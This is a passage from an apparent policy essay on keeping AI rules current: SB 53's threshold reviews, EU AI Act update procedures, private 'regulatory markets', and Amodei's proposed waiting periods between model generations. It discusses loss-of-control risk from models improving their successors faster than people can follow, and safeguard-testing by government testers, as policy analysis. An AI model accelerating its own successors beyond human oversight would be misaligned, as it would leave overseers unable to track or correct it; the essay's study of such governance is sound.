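| SB 53, California | Definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Every year, first by 1 January 2027 | California's legislature |

Article 112 requires annual checks of two lists but not of the compute threshold, which probably goes out of date faster than either list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act if they fall within areas already on the list and pose a comparable risk, but it cannot add prohibited practices. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July 2026 amendment introduced two prohibitions. Adding them took a full legislative procedure.

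SB 53 is the better model for a threshold. It requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and sets criteria for the review. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. The criteria favour a threshold based on computing power over one based on capability scores, because a developer can calculate the computing power in advance.

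The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, less than a month from now, but the department can only recommend changes. If it proposed a new threshold in that report and the legislature passed a bill in September, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the evidence would be at least a year, or three doublings, old. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but they need a two-thirds majority.

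A mandatory review may also produce only a report, and a busy ministry can miss the deadline. The EU's rules on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. Sweden sued after the Commission missed that date, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

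Sweden could win its case because the law set a specific date. Article 51 requires the Commission to act only "when necessary", so a member state that wanted a new compute threshold would first have to prove that one was needed. If the legislature required the Commission to publish a decision on the threshold every January, with reasons even when the number stayed the same, the Commission would still choose the figure but could no longer postpone the question indefinitely.

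### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose taking most of this work away from governments. They argue that legislatures and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn what the public wants into technical requirements, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable.

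Under one proposal, the government would decide what AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Every company covered by the law would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for clients. The regulator would set the requirements, choose the tests and check compliance. The government would measure whether each regulator's clients achieve the required outcomes, and could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

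For self-driving cars, the outcome could be a maximum number of serious accidents per million kilometres. One regulator might rely on simulations and another on sensor data from the road. If a new kind of simulation predicted accidents better, the first regulator could adopt it the following week, because the law would specify only the accident rate. A private regulator that updated its tests every month, after a month of preparation, would have a revision lag of three months, which is shorter than one doubling time at the current pace.

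The comparison with cars also shows the main weakness, because regulators can count road accidents but can't wait for several AI-assisted biological attacks to find out which private regulator is best. For rare disasters, the government needs a substitute measure, such as how often its own testers get past a model's safeguards or how many near misses occur. Choosing and updating these measures takes the same technical expertise that governments are said to lack, though they would need less of it because a government team can check a sample of results without writing every method.

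Companies may also prefer the most lenient regulator. With only 5 to 15 providers at the frontier, the market would be small. If three private regulators shared nine developers equally, losing one client would cost a regulator a third of its income, which would give each developer leverage over its regulator. The government could collect the fees and assign regulators to companies, which would protect the regulators' independence but remove much of the competition meant to improve their methods.

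Europe has long used a partial version of this idea. Private firms called notified bodies check many products before sale, and manufacturers choose and pay them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices themselves, but must act when evidence suggests a device may not comply. A law creating private AI regulators would need to set out such duties from the start.

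EU law would also limit how much the private regulators could decide. In *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that a European authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers to private bodies but not broad discretion over policy. The Court has since accepted wider powers for EU agencies, but these are public bodies under legal supervision. Testing whether a model can break into a network looks like a technical task, but deciding how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable looks like policy. The legislature or the Commission would therefore have to set the acceptable level of risk first, in terms precise enough for a court to review.

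A voluntary version would be easier to introduce. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed some protection in lawsuits for developers certified by private bodies that the state had designated. In the EU, the AI Office's criteria for external evaluators could develop toward a similar scheme without new legislation, provided the AI Office still made the final decision about compliance.

### Slowing the models

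All of these proposals try to update the rules faster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues instead that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

A second essay in November outlined possible US legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Its most concrete measure is a waiting period before a company could use a significantly stronger new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives a recommended length of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is starting with 14 days. The aim is to prevent models from improving their successors in a loop that people can no longer follow. Safety and security work could continue during Anthropic's wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

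The other principles, as Parekh summarizes them, include compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block both releases and training inside a company. Capability thresholds would also stop a company from training or deploying a model without matching progress in safety and security. The plan resembles regulatory markets in using licensed testers, but the power to block training goes well beyond what notified bodies can do in Europe.

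The table gives a rough estimate of how much a waiting period could help with the revision lag. It assumes that the length of tasks models can handle doubles with each new generation, that a generation takes four months, and that all progress towards the next one stops during the wait. The last assumption is far too strong, because researchers could continue working with older models, so the table shows the greatest effect the wait could have. The 42-month lag applies to the code if a full redraft begins in July 2027, and the eight-month lag applies to a committee that drafts for four months and then immediately starts the next draft.

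| Wait after each new model | Doubling time in months | Doublings missed at a 42-month lag | Doublings missed at an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 4.5 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| 60 days | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 90 days | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |

Even with the longest wait, a slow procedure remains six doublings behind. Shortening the lag to eight months helps more, even with no wait. A waiting period is more useful as a fixed window after each new model, when evaluators can find out which tests have stopped working. Maintainers who need a month to prepare a new test list could publish it before the model is used to help develop its successor. A narrow revision of the code would take 102 days on an optimistic estimate, missing a 90-day window by 12 days. A company could also still sell the model during the wait, so the wait protects the public only from the next generation.

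Critics who fear a loss of control think the numbers are much too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares them to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. A delay of 14 days after each would add up to 84 days. Delays of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is a real delay but still less than the two years between reviews of the code.

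Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Some evidence suggests that even short delays are useful. During the six-week postponement of its next training run, Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is self-reported and does not show how serious the issues were.

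Competition is a harder problem for a company acting alone. Lotz reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies but not against foreign ones, so the September essay also called for coordination with China. Support in the United States is also uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

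A waiting period would also depend on a definition of which models are "significantly" stronger than their predecessors, and that definition can become outdated. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none large enough to count. Comparing each model with the strongest one that has already completed a wait would prevent this, because the small improvements would add up. The comparison would still need a test hard enough that the two models do not both score near the maximum.

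The EU could not introduce such a wait through the code's guidance or a delegated act. A ban on using a company's own model for its own research is a new obligation, so the Parliament and the Council would have to decide on it. They would also have to settle how far the Act applies to development before release, the question that has complicated the Commission's response to the 2026 incidents.
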